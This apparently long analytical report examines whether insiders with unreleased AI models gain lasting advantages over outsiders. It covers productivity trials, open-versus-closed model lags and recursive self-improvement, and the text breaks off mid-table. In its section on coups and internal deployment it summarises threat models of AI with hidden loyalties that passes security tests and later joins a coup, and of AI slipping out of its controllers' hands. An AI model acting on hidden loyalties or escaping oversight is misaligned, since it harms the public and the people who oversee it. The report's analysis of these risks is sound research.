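Anthropic regularly tests its new models internally by having each one try to make some training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and the still-unreleased Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. On Anthropic's hardest and least specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. These figures are Anthropic's own and unaudited, and the company published them days after filing to sell shares to the public.

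The rise from 3 to 52 measures how well the models speed up code, which is only one part of a researcher's job. It does not mean that a researcher with Mythos gets 17 times as much done as one with Opus 4. Engineers have presumably already removed the easiest inefficiencies from the code Anthropic uses for its important training runs. The two models were also eleven months apart, and by April 2026 outsiders could use much newer public models than Opus 4.

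Models improve fastest at work whose results a computer can check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026), examines public models on work relevant to AI research, including longer and more open-ended tasks than those in METR's older tests. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models had to score philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

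The training method helps explain the difference. Reinforcement learning needs a way to reward success, which is easy when a program either runs correctly or fails. It is much harder when success is poorly defined or takes years to judge, as with choosing a new research direction.

Early access is therefore likely to be worth more to a programmer or a security tester than to someone whose work is mostly judgement. A chief executive with an unreleased model might get much better software from her engineers but only slightly better advice on strategy. Unreleased models could have better judgement than the public ones in these tests, but judgement is hard to train for in those models too.

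### More code without as much more software

Many productivity figures measure output, such as the number of lines of code or documents people produce. People usually care more about the outcome, meaning what the output achieves. A company that writes twice as much code has not necessarily made its software twice as useful.

Anthropic reported that each of its engineers was merging (adding to the shared version of a program) eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

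The true gain could still be large. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used standard economic models to estimate how much a researcher's total output would rise if they produced eight times as much code. In every model he tried, coding agents alone more than doubled total output. These estimates assume that the new code is as good as the old and no more verbose, which is a strong assumption for code written by AI. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with him, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did.

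*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed 802 developers at a company with a mandate to double output. AI came to write about 90% of pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

The company kept up by merging more changes without human review. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. AI-written changes that people did review took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging. Developers merged them as often as other changes, which is a good sign for their quality, though it may partly reflect lighter checking.

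Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads. Downloads may rise later, since finished software takes time to find users, but an increase in code alone is weak evidence that they will.

People with better models face the same obstacles as everyone else in putting their work to use. A software company with early access might write more code than its rivals but still have to wait for reviewers, regulators or customers. An AI developer is unusually well placed to put its work to use, because much of its research produces better models that it can test and use at once. The augmentation gain could therefore be larger for the developer's own researchers than for most of its early-access customers.

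### What controlled trials have found

Surveys and company figures can't show what people would have achieved without AI. Researchers usually run randomised trials to find out, and in two of the best-known trials, AI helped much less than people expected.

In early 2025, METR (2025) studied 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. It randomly allowed or barred AI use on each of 246 real tasks. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, yet the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster. This is one reason METR distrusts polls in which people estimate their own productivity.

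The result is now mainly of historical interest, because the models of early 2025 were much weaker. In newer data that METR (2026) published in February, returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more. The estimate probably understates the time saved, because many developers had become reluctant to work without AI and did not submit some of the tasks for which they most wanted it. As people come to depend on AI, a fair control group of people who work without it becomes harder to find, which is another reason to compare models with each other.

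The second trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Together, the tasks modelled part of the work of producing a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

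The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. A later analysis estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. A value below 1 would mean that AI reduced the chance of success. The trial therefore can't rule out a considerable benefit, and stronger models might provide one.

The beginners in this trial's control group had no AI but could still search the internet, so the trial measured AI's advantage over a realistic alternative. Models had already done well on written biology tests, but the trial suggests that the models' knowledge was much less useful to people who also needed practical skill, which a better model might not supply.

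### Whether novices or experts gain more

Giving everyone a good model would narrow the differences between people if beginners gain most from it, but could widen them if experts do. There is evidence of beginners gaining most in some kinds of work and experts in others.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during conversations with customers. On average, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour with it. Less experienced and less skilled agents worked faster and better, while the most skilled gained only a little speed and their quality fell slightly. The researchers think the assistant passed on the habits of the best agents, who therefore had less to learn from it.

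*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis et al., 2024) found nearly the opposite among small-business owners in Kenya. A random group of the 640 entrepreneurs in the trial got an AI mentor that offered business advice over WhatsApp. On average, the mentor made no clear difference to revenue and profit. But entrepreneurs who had been doing well before the trial improved by about 15%, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse. Both groups asked for advice, so the difference must lie in what they asked or what they did with the answers.

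A model helps beginners most when it supplies the judgement they lack, but experts have the advantage when users have to supply it themselves. A support agent who gets a suggested reply to a familiar kind of problem can usually see at once whether it suits the customer. A shop owner who asks how to increase sales gets several plausible ideas and has to choose one that suits her shop, and she may lose money before she finds out that she chose badly.

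Software development may be changing from the second kind of work into the first. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions of its coding tool, Claude Code, partly to learn whether people with no formal coding experience could direct an AI agent through complex technical work. It says it doesn't have a full answer yet. If they can, people will need less coding expertise to use models well as the models improve.

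For now, most people with privileged access are already experts. AI researchers and approved security testers know which problems matter and can often tell when a model is wrong. METR found that models are weak at judgement, which suggests that this knowledge is still valuable, so experts would probably achieve more than beginners with the same model. Trials with average workers may therefore underestimate how much an unreleased model helps the people who have access to it. The customer-support trial is a reason for caution, though, because its best agents had little left to gain.

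### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have given one group of people an unreleased model and a similar group the best public one. How much more insiders can do with unreleased models is therefore still a guess, though another survey gives a rough idea of what a short lead might be worth.

In that survey, METR (2026) asked people how much AI tools had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. With one wording, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected it to be 2.5 times as valuable in March 2027.

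According to those answers, someone with the tools of March 2026 produced about 1.5 times as much value as someone with the tools of a year earlier. If the improvement was steady, a three-month lead added about 11%. Under the forecast for the following year, it would add about 6%. These figures are rough, because METR has doubts about the size of the answers and because people also became better at using AI over the year, a skill that early access to a model would not have given them by itself.

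An advantage of 6% or 11% is useful but much smaller than the twofold gain the Slack polls seem to imply. Anthropic's researchers may well gain more than an ordinary user, because they can use far more computing power and know their models better. The average also hides larger gains on tasks like writing exploits, where a new model can succeed at something the public one almost never manages.

A developer could settle much of this with a small trial. Before launching a model, it could randomly choose whether its engineers use the new model or the best public one for each task, then have people who don't know which was used judge the finished work. Anthropic could run such a trial during its 14-day wait, when only some of its researchers can use a new model, by assigning the model at random within its safety teams. Simply comparing researchers who have access with those who don't would prove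 little, because the two groups do different work.

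## Whether a lead grows, holds or fades

Suppose a developer's staff are 10% more productive than outsiders this month because they have a better model. Their lead may fade when outsiders get the same model three months later, or it may last or grow if the staff use those three months to build something better. Premise 3 requires the lead to last or grow.

### Lags and ratios

A lead has a size as well as a lag. Its size is a ratio, meaning how many times more capable the leader's models are at a given moment on some measure. If capability doubles at regular intervals, a simple formula connects the two:

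ratio = 2^(lag / doubling time)

| Lag | Doubling time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 2 |
| 4 months | 2 months | 4 |
| 8 months | 4 months | 4 |

A constant lag gives a constant ratio between leader and followers only while the doubling time stays the same. If progress speeds up for everyone and followers remain four months behind, the ratio grows. Halving the doubling time squares the ratio, as doubling the lag would. To keep the ratio at 2 when the doubling time falls from four months to two, followers have to cut their lag from four months to two as well.

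This may already be happening, since METR estimates that Anthropic's models have recently improved 1.9 times as fast as before. If rivals have sped up equally and are still the same number of months behind, the gap in capability is now larger. If they haven't sped up, the lag in months is growing too. A follower that needs a year to match six months of Anthropic's progress falls another six months behind over that year. METR's study covers only Anthropic, but Google may be speeding up too. Freedom Bunker quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick as saying in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement".

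The size of the ratio depends on what one measures. METR often rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take. A ratio of 2 on that measure means one model can complete tasks twice as long as the other can, but the gain in productivity may be much smaller. Suppose a project includes 16 hours of work that an engineer can hand to AI and five hours that only she can do. Setting up and checking each AI task takes her 15 minutes. With a model that handles four-hour tasks, she needs four assignments and the project takes six hours of her time. With a model that handles eight-hour tasks, she needs two, and it takes five and a half. She gets through such projects only 9% faster. The ratio can also understate an advantage, for example if a task is slightly too long for the weaker model and can't be split up.

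### When AI speeds up AI research

The lag formula takes the doubling time as given. But if AI helps to build better AI, the speed of progress depends on how good the models already are. A common way to describe this is the equation

dA/dt = k·A^p

A is the capability of a group's AI, dA/dt is how fast it improves, k is the group's basic research speed, and p is the strength of the feedback. If p is 1, doubling A doubles the rate of improvement, so growth is exponential. If p is below 1, doubling A less than doubles the rate, and growth is slower than exponential. If p is above 1, growth is faster than exponential.

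Take two groups with the same k of 1 a year. The leader starts with a capability of 2 and the follower with 1.

| p | Time elapsed | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Lag throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 years | 11.7 | 9.0 | 1.3 | 10 months |
| 1 | 4 years | 109.2 | 54.6 | 2.0 | 8 months |
| 1.5 | 1 year | 23.3 | 4.0 | 5.8 | 7 months |

With weak feedback (p = 0.5), the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's falls from 2 to 1.3, although the absolute difference grows from 1 to 2.7. With p = 1, the ratio stays at 2. With strong feedback (p = 1.5), it reaches 5.8 after a year and diverges after about 17 months, when the leader's capability becomes infinite while the follower's is still below 12.

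The lag, however, stays constant in all three cases. The same equation describes both groups, so the follower reaches each level a fixed number of months after the leader. The ratio between their levels at any moment is the factor by which the leader has improved over a period as long as the lag. A rival seven months behind could therefore be almost level with the leader or far below it, depending on how much the leader has improved in those seven months.

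No real AI will become infinitely capable. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay published by Forethought, treats a prediction of infinite capability as a sign that the equation must stop matching reality some time earlier. It also highlights the generation time, which is the time from one model to the successor it helps to build. Capability can't become infinite unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero, and faster-than-exponential growth would probably end once developers could shorten it no further. A compulsory wait before a new model may work on its successor would set a minimum generation time.

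The essay also explains where p might come from. Suppose AI can do research as well as a person, and A measures its efficiency, so that doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers a company can run on the same chips. In a standard economic model of research, p is then 1 + λ − β. λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra researchers. It is at most 1, since researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. So p exceeds 1 if λ is greater than β.

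A lead can also grow without strong feedback. The table gives both groups the same k, but a developer with more chips and better researchers has a higher one. If the leader's k is 1.5 and the follower's is 1, the ratio rises from 2 to 3.3 in a year even when p is 1. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar distinction with a "reproduction number", which compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. Small improvements build on each other from one generation of models to the next only if that number is above 1. In the paper's simplest model, making research more productive across the board speeds up progress without changing the number. Anthropic's acceleration could therefore reflect a higher k and doesn't by itself show that p is above 1.

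### Imitation and leakage

The example so far leaves out copying, but real followers read the leader's papers, hire its staff and study its products. Suppose copying adds to the follower's growth at a yearly rate of half the gap between the two groups. With p = 1, the ratio then falls from 2 to 1.4 after one year and to 1.07 after four. With p = 1.5, the ratio after one year is about 2.5, compared with 5.8 without copying. The ratio still grows without limit later, because the leader's own growth outpaces a fixed rate of copying.

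*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) lists the ways a group without access can get an adequate substitute. The group can develop one itself, steal the model's parameters, benefit from a leak, train its own model on the leader's output (distillation), buy access through an intermediary, or wait for a competitor or foreign developer to release something similar. In Commey's model, each route has a yearly rate of success, and the rates add if the routes are independent. For example, if a successful theft and a rival's release would each take two years on average, the group waits an average of one year for whichever comes first.

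Few groups have all these routes. Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, take about 1.05 years on average to get a substitute, and that ordinary defenders take about 1.43 years. These values are illustrative, not measured, but the difference is plausible because a hospital can't steal a model's parameters or run a distillation campaign. So imitation may spread a capability from one company to several companies and governments well before anyone else gets it.

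Leaders can also make copying harder. In Commey's model, the routes to copying are independent, but a developer that never releases a model closes several at once. Nobody can buy the unreleased model's output to train on, no intermediary can resell access, and rivals have less idea of what to aim for.

### How strong the feedback is

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful public attempt to estimate the strength of the feedback. It examines whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress with no growth in human labour or computing power. Its measure, the total elasticity, corresponds to p, and acceleration sustains itself if this elasticity is above 1. That condition can be rearranged to require that the product of three numbers exceed 1.

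- **The return to research** compares growth in the efficiency of algorithms with growth in research effort. The economists estimate that both have tripled each year, which gives a return of 1.
- **The response of capability to better algorithms** is about 6.5. When algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient, models gain about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).
- **The response of research to better models** is how much more effective research becomes with each extra ECI point. There is almost no direct evidence for this number.

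An extra ECI point has to make research about 15% more productive to meet the condition, since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is roughly 1. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by 15%.

The economists then roughly estimate the actual gain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers, and Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, or three-fifths of what the condition requires. With feedback this weak, a lead in algorithms tends to shrink unless the leader also adds researchers and chips faster than its rivals.

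Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and they expect the gain per point has been rising. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" in a note (METR, 2026) and don't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

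More recent but very weak evidence could put Anthropic above the threshold of 15% a point. In Slack polls that METR saw, Anthropic's staff reported twice as large a gain from the company's best internal model as from Mythos 5. At 15% a point, productivity doubles over five points, so the reported gain exceeds the threshold if the internal model scores fewer than five points above Mythos 5. The polls also concern individuals, not the whole research effort.

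The technology writer Ramez Naam is much more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he says he thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. The two estimates are closer than they look, because much depends on how far one believes the gain the engineers reported. If their true gain over those 16 points was 1.5 times instead of four, each point added less than 3%, and the feedback was about six times too weak.

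Naam relies partly on OpenAI's records of how its models perform on real research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without human help only 86% of the time. Their success rate fell to 80% at a task length of about 15 minutes, and they did no better in July than in the earlier months of 2026. Extrapolating from benchmark scores would have put the task length for 80% success at about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol. Naam also cites Anthropic's data on its own research, in which Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90% of tasks but completes none alone.

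These records are good evidence that fully automated research was not close in the summer of 2026, but weaker evidence that the feedback is weak, because a model that needs help every 15 minutes can still save a researcher a lot of time.

METR's study of Anthropic appeared after both estimates and led several forecasters to expect faster progress. thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* includes among them the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. thezvi puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. In an August 2025 METR survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert had given only a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that growth in effective computing power would triple by 2029. Effective computing power counts better algorithms as well as more chips. The questions differ, so the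 numbers aren't directly comparable. According to thezvi, METR observed no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found no consensus among experts on whether progress will accelerate or level off. More data may not settle the question, because people with different assumptions about how AI research works can interpret the same figures differently.

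Feedback could also be strong for a while and then weaken. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will be better at improving some parts of model training than others. Suppose two training processes use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one. Cutting that process's computing needs to a tenth reduces the total by 45%. Another tenfold cut reduces the remaining total by only 8%. During a spurt the leader's ratio grows, but followers who are a fixed number of months behind go through the same spurt later, and the ratio returns to about its old level. After that, the leader keeps a larger advantage only if it used the temporary one to gain something lasting.

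An acceleration might be narrow as well as short, because models improve fastest at work that a computer can check. The lead might then grow mainly in software and mathematics. But Cunningham and colleagues also warn that developers who differ only slightly in technical skill could end up with large differences in capability and power.

### How fast others are catching up

Open-weight models offer the best public measure of the lag, because nobody decides who may use them. Several groups have compared them with the best closed models. The research organisation Epoch AI uses overall scores on its Capabilities Index. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared success rates on 70 narrow cybersecurity tasks, and The Decoder reports that AISI's wider comparison also included attacks on simulated networks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek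 V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model. *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 benchmarks, some with public questions and some with private ones. Amodei also gave an estimate in the November essay that Freedom Bunker summarises.

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models on the ECI, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| The Decoder on AISI's results, July 2026 | Open and closed models on cybersecurity tasks | 4 to 7 months |
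| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | About 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models on public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models on private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| Amodei, reported by Freedom Bunker, November 2026 | Leading US developers and Chinese models | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months |

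Much of the spread probably comes from the tests used. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so public benchmarks are likely to overstate the ability of models that are trying to catch up. The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, compared with four months on the overall index.

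It isn't clear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Epoch AI measured an average lag of three months in October 2025, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says it has widened slightly since then. In cybersecurity the lag seems to have narrowed from the six to ten months that AISI found for open models in internal tests in 2025, though AISI adds that its latest result doesn't predict future gaps. None of these figures is evidence that the leaders are out of reach.

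Followers may be closer in practical use than they used to be. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that hardly anyone did valuable work with DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model of January 2025, but that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that drove Anthropic's growth. Freedom Bunker reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI published on 4 November, came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on the Respan Index ranking.

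However, the measured lags all give the time since a closed model first did what an open model can do now. Someone who wants an open model as good as today's best closed one may have to wait much longer if the frontier has just jumped. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June, using an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2 scored 51, which matched GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 was already at 60.

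Epoch's figures also show why a short lag can hide a large gap. The average lag of four months corresponded to a gap of 8 ECI points. Naam cites an Epoch rule of thumb that five points correspond to about one doubling of the task length a model can handle, so eight points are roughly a threefold difference. A four-month lag with a four-month doubling time would imply only a twofold difference.

### The months before release

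These comparisons measure the time between release dates, but a developer's staff start using a model before its release. That head start adds to the lag for people who rely on open-weight models.

Anthropic's researchers had an early version of Mythos about three and a half months before the public got Fable 5. If an open-weight equivalent arrives four months after the public release, its users will be about seven and a half months behind Anthropic's staff. With a doubling time of four months, measuring the lag from internal access instead of public release raises the ratio from 2 to 3.7.

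The head start was probably shorter for GPT-6 Astra. Willison (2026) noticed a steep rise in the median OpenAI researcher's spending on AI from late July, and guessed that staff got the model then. OpenAI released it in early September, which would make the head start about six weeks.

Moonshot's researchers also use their models before release. If they and Anthropic's staff each get a two-month head start, the lag between the two groups is the same as the lag between their companies' releases. The head start adds to that lag for an outside user who has to wait both for the leader to release and for the follower to catch up.

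Holding models back also distorts public comparisons. Epoch and AISI compare models that people can use, so if the leading developers stop releasing their best ones, open models will seem to catch up even as the unreleased models move further ahead. These comparisons would leave out Anthropic's three internal models, which Rodriguez describes as better than any the public has seen. Although a shrinking lag between released models is good for people who use them, it is weak evidence of how far ahead the insiders are.

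### Cheaper capability and more expensive frontiers

Even after others can get a capability, they may not be able to afford much of it, but prices for a fixed level of performance have fallen quickly. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability falls to between a third and a tenth of its earlier level each year. Anthropic's price for using Mythos also fell by about two-thirds between April and November 2026, although the model got stronger. According to Freedom Bunker, Chinese open-weight models are up to 30 times cheaper than American ones.

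Spending at the frontier is rising, however, because stronger models can do more work and people set them longer tasks. The chart that Willison discusses shows the median OpenAI researcher's AI use rising from almost nothing in February to about $150 a day in early July and roughly $600 a day by late August. One day at that rate costs as much as two and a half years of a $20 monthly subscription, though the comparison is rough because subscriptions often include more use than the same money would buy at list prices. Epoch's researchers also find that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the supply of chips to produce them, which could slow the fall in prices.

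Smaller developers that copy the leader's methods but lack its data centres may also gain less from them than the leader did, because some improvements help only with a great deal of computing power. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that better algorithms made initial training 2.5 times as efficient each year at the largest scale but only 1.5 times at small scale.

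For a user with a small budget, the lag therefore includes the time until a capability becomes affordable. If the price of running a capability falls to a third each year, a school that can pay only a ninth of today's price will wait two years after the model goes on sale. The school will then be far better equipped than it is now, but two years behind anyone who could pay on the first day, and further behind the developer's own staff.

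## From better tools to power over others

Premise 4 requires an advantage to become power over others. A translator who uses an unreleased model to finish twice as many books as her competitors has an advantage. She would have power over them if she could decide which books they translate or what they earn, whether or not they agreed.

An advantage is most likely to become power in a contest whose result binds the losers, such as an election, a war or a takeover bid. The side with the better model usually needs something else too, such as money, an audience or an army, and the other side has to fail to respond in time. Even a short lead can be enough, since a party that has a better model for only three months could win an election in that time and then govern for years.

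Controlling a model can also give a company power without making its own staff more productive. When OpenAI decided to stop supplying Cursor with models, it limited what that company could sell.

### Coups that need few people

The most extreme case is a coup. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for Forethought, that AI more broadly capable than humans would let a very small group, or even one person, seize power. They think this could happen in an established democracy.

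Until now, anyone who wanted to take over a state has needed many people to cooperate. Soldiers had to follow orders, officials had to keep the ministries running, and any of them could refuse. In August 1991, hardliners detained the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, but special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building in Moscow, and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI could control weapons, run an administration and watch for dissent, plotters could manage without most of these people.

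The report identifies three risk factors. First, military or political leaders could replace their personnel with AI that is loyal to them personally instead of to the law. Second, AI could have secret loyalties. For example, the head of an AI project could have military robots built that pass every security test and later take part in a coup. Third, a few senior people in a company or government could have exclusive access to superhuman AI, which they could use for weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion or cyberattacks.

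Exclusive access is dangerous because nobody else has an equally capable model to help them detect a plot or defend against it. It also makes secret loyalties harder to find, since fewer people can examine the model. But most privileged access in 2026 was much less exclusive. When about 50 organisations could use Mythos Preview, a plotter at one of them would have faced the others with the same model, as well as Anthropic.

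The scenario also requires AI that can replace people almost entirely. In Anthropic's data from the summer of 2026, Claude completed no research tasks alone, so a plotter who relied on such models would still have needed many human helpers. Even with much better models, plotters who dismissed the people who could check what the AI was doing might seize power and then lose it to the AI. That risk could deter a careful plotter, but it wouldn't protect the public from a reckless one.

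### Power that grows inside a company

A company could also gain power gradually, without anyone planning a coup. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, argues that internal deployment could let this happen undetected. Outsiders have followed AI progress partly by watching companies buy chips and build data centres. If a company's models mainly improve its software, its capabilities could grow rapidly without these signs.

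In one of the report's scenarios, an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next model. They may begin with harmless aims and drift towards personal ones. Corporate abuses normally involve employees who carry out instructions and leave a paper trail, but here the AI carries out the instructions.

Stix and colleagues also doubt that the usual limits on corporate power would hold. Regulators might be too slow to respond to a company that makes decisions at the speed of its AI, and workers have little bargaining power if the company barely needs them. Governments could come to depend on the company's AI for intelligence analysis or strategic advice, which would give the company political influence even if it never sought any.

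METR's work at Anthropic partly supports the point about detection. Outsiders learned how much faster the company's models were improving because Anthropic let METR see its data. But using AI to compete across the whole economy would be harder to hide than internal research. A company would need enormous numbers of chips to run its AI, even if better software had produced it, and would have to sell things, hire contractors or sign agreements.

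### Four routes from advantage to power

The people with the best models could try to gain power through markets, research, cyberattacks or persuasion, but each route requires more than a good model.

| Route | What the leader also needs | What could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Market dominance | Capital, customers, private data and some way to keep competitors out | Rivals with similar models, customers who switch, competition law |
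| Research lead | Chips, skilled staff and control over how others use the results | Copying, slow physical experiments, shortages of chips |
| Cyber capability | Unrepaired targets, people willing to attack them and a use for what they take or disable | Repairs, backups, retaliation, defenders with similar models |
| Persuasion | A large audience and repeated contact with it | Opposing campaigns, platform rules, inattention and forgetting |

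### Trading on a release or trading with a model

The documented cases in financial markets involve people trading on early information rather than using a better model. Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed an employee for using confidential information to trade on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. The analytics firm Unusual Whales also found 77 suspicious positions linked to OpenAI news. In one episode, 13 newly created accounts bet more than $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI launched its web browser. The timing doesn't establish who placed the bets.

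*FBI Claims Google Employee Won Over $1M On Polymarket Bets* (Hively, 2026) reports that US authorities have charged a Google employee with insider trading after he won more than $1 million on the same kind of bet, allegedly by using company data. That data would have been just as valuable to someone who had never used an AI model.

Knowing about a new model early can also be worth money in the stock market. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reports that a badly configured website exposed nearly 3,000 internal Anthropic documents, including drafts that called the model far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities. Anyone who had known about Mythos a week earlier could have profited by betting against the security companies whose shares fell on the news.

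Anthropic's shares have traded since 19 November. IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* (2026) reports that up to 303 million more could become eligible for sale on 15 December, when some restrictions on existing shareholders end. Staff with shares to sell may know more about unreleased models than the buyers do, but insider-trading law forbids them from trading on important nonpublic information.

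There appears to be no documented case of a developer or favoured customer making money by using an unreleased model to trade. A fund that had done so would have little reason to disclose it, so the lack of cases is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

Public models have been poor traders on their own. Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* describes Alpha Arena, which gave eight leading models $10,000 each in four two-week contests. Only six of the 32 results were profitable, and together the models lost about a third of their capital. Two weeks is too short to judge a trading strategy, but the models bought and sold too often, a basic error that human traders also make.

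The hedge fund Situational Awareness illustrates how hard it is to separate a model's contribution from everything else. The fund, run by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, recently reported spending $18 million a year on Claude to help it choose stocks. According to IBTimes UK, it gained 439% in the first half of 2026, lost 65% in the third quarter and was still up 88.5% for the year. Duprey (2026), in *AI-Driven Hedge Fund Spends $49,315 a Day On Claude*, blames the loss on borrowing, which reached as much as four times the fund's own capital and forced it to sell when technology shares fell. The fund had also bet heavily on companies that supply the AI industry, so its results are not good evidence of what Claude added. The example also involves heavy paid use rather than early access.

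Private data can matter more than the best model. The hedge fund Bridgewater and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab trained an open-weight model on Bridgewater investors' judgements about which documents mattered. The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* reports that this model was right 84.7% of the time, against 78.2% for the best frontier model they tested, and cost nearly 14 times less to run. The two companies ran the test themselves and have an interest in the result. If the result is right, a firm with valuable data and no privileged access can beat one with a stronger general model, at least on narrow tasks.

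Trading profits make a firm rich, but they give it power over others only if it can use the money to buy out competitors, influence politicians or control something that others need. Stix and colleagues describe a more direct route, in which an AI company uses its models as a workforce and outcompetes human businesses in almost any sector it enters. Customers could benefit greatly at first. The danger would come later, if the other businesses had closed and new ones couldn't get models good enough to compete.

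### Research and cyberattacks

A research lead can strengthen the other three routes by giving the company better models for trading, hacking and persuasion. The research itself gives its owner little control if everyone can use the results, as they could use a published proof in mathematics. But a patent can give the owner control that lasts much longer than the lead. If a developer's unreleased model finds a better battery material three months before anyone else would have, the developer may be able to patent it and set the terms of its use for about 20 years. Somebody still has to make and test a material found on a computer, though, and a better model may not speed up that laboratory work.

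Cyber capability is closer to power in the ordinary sense, because an attacker can read a rival's plans or threaten to shut down a hospital. After finding a flaw, the attacker has to reach a system that still has it, stay hidden, and be able to benefit from what it steals or disables. Intelligence agencies already have the targets, the staff and the legal protection, so Mythos would probably add more to an agency's power than to a bank's. When unreleased OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, they showed real ability to attack, but OpenAI gained no control over the company.

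Project Glasswing gave defenders a chance to fix their software first, although partners that scanned open-source code also learned about flaws in systems that other people were still running. *De ce noul model de AI al Anthropic este considerat prea periculos*, an article on the Romanian news site Gândul, reports that after the April announcement the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting with Wall Street leaders. Specialists warned that a competitor or an open-source project might soon make a comparable model public. That would end the first group's exclusive advantage but also give criminals the same capability.

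### Persuasion

The best experimental evidence concerns persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as targets of persuasion. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or AI persuader, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was human or AI. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

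| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's advantage over them |
|---|---|---|
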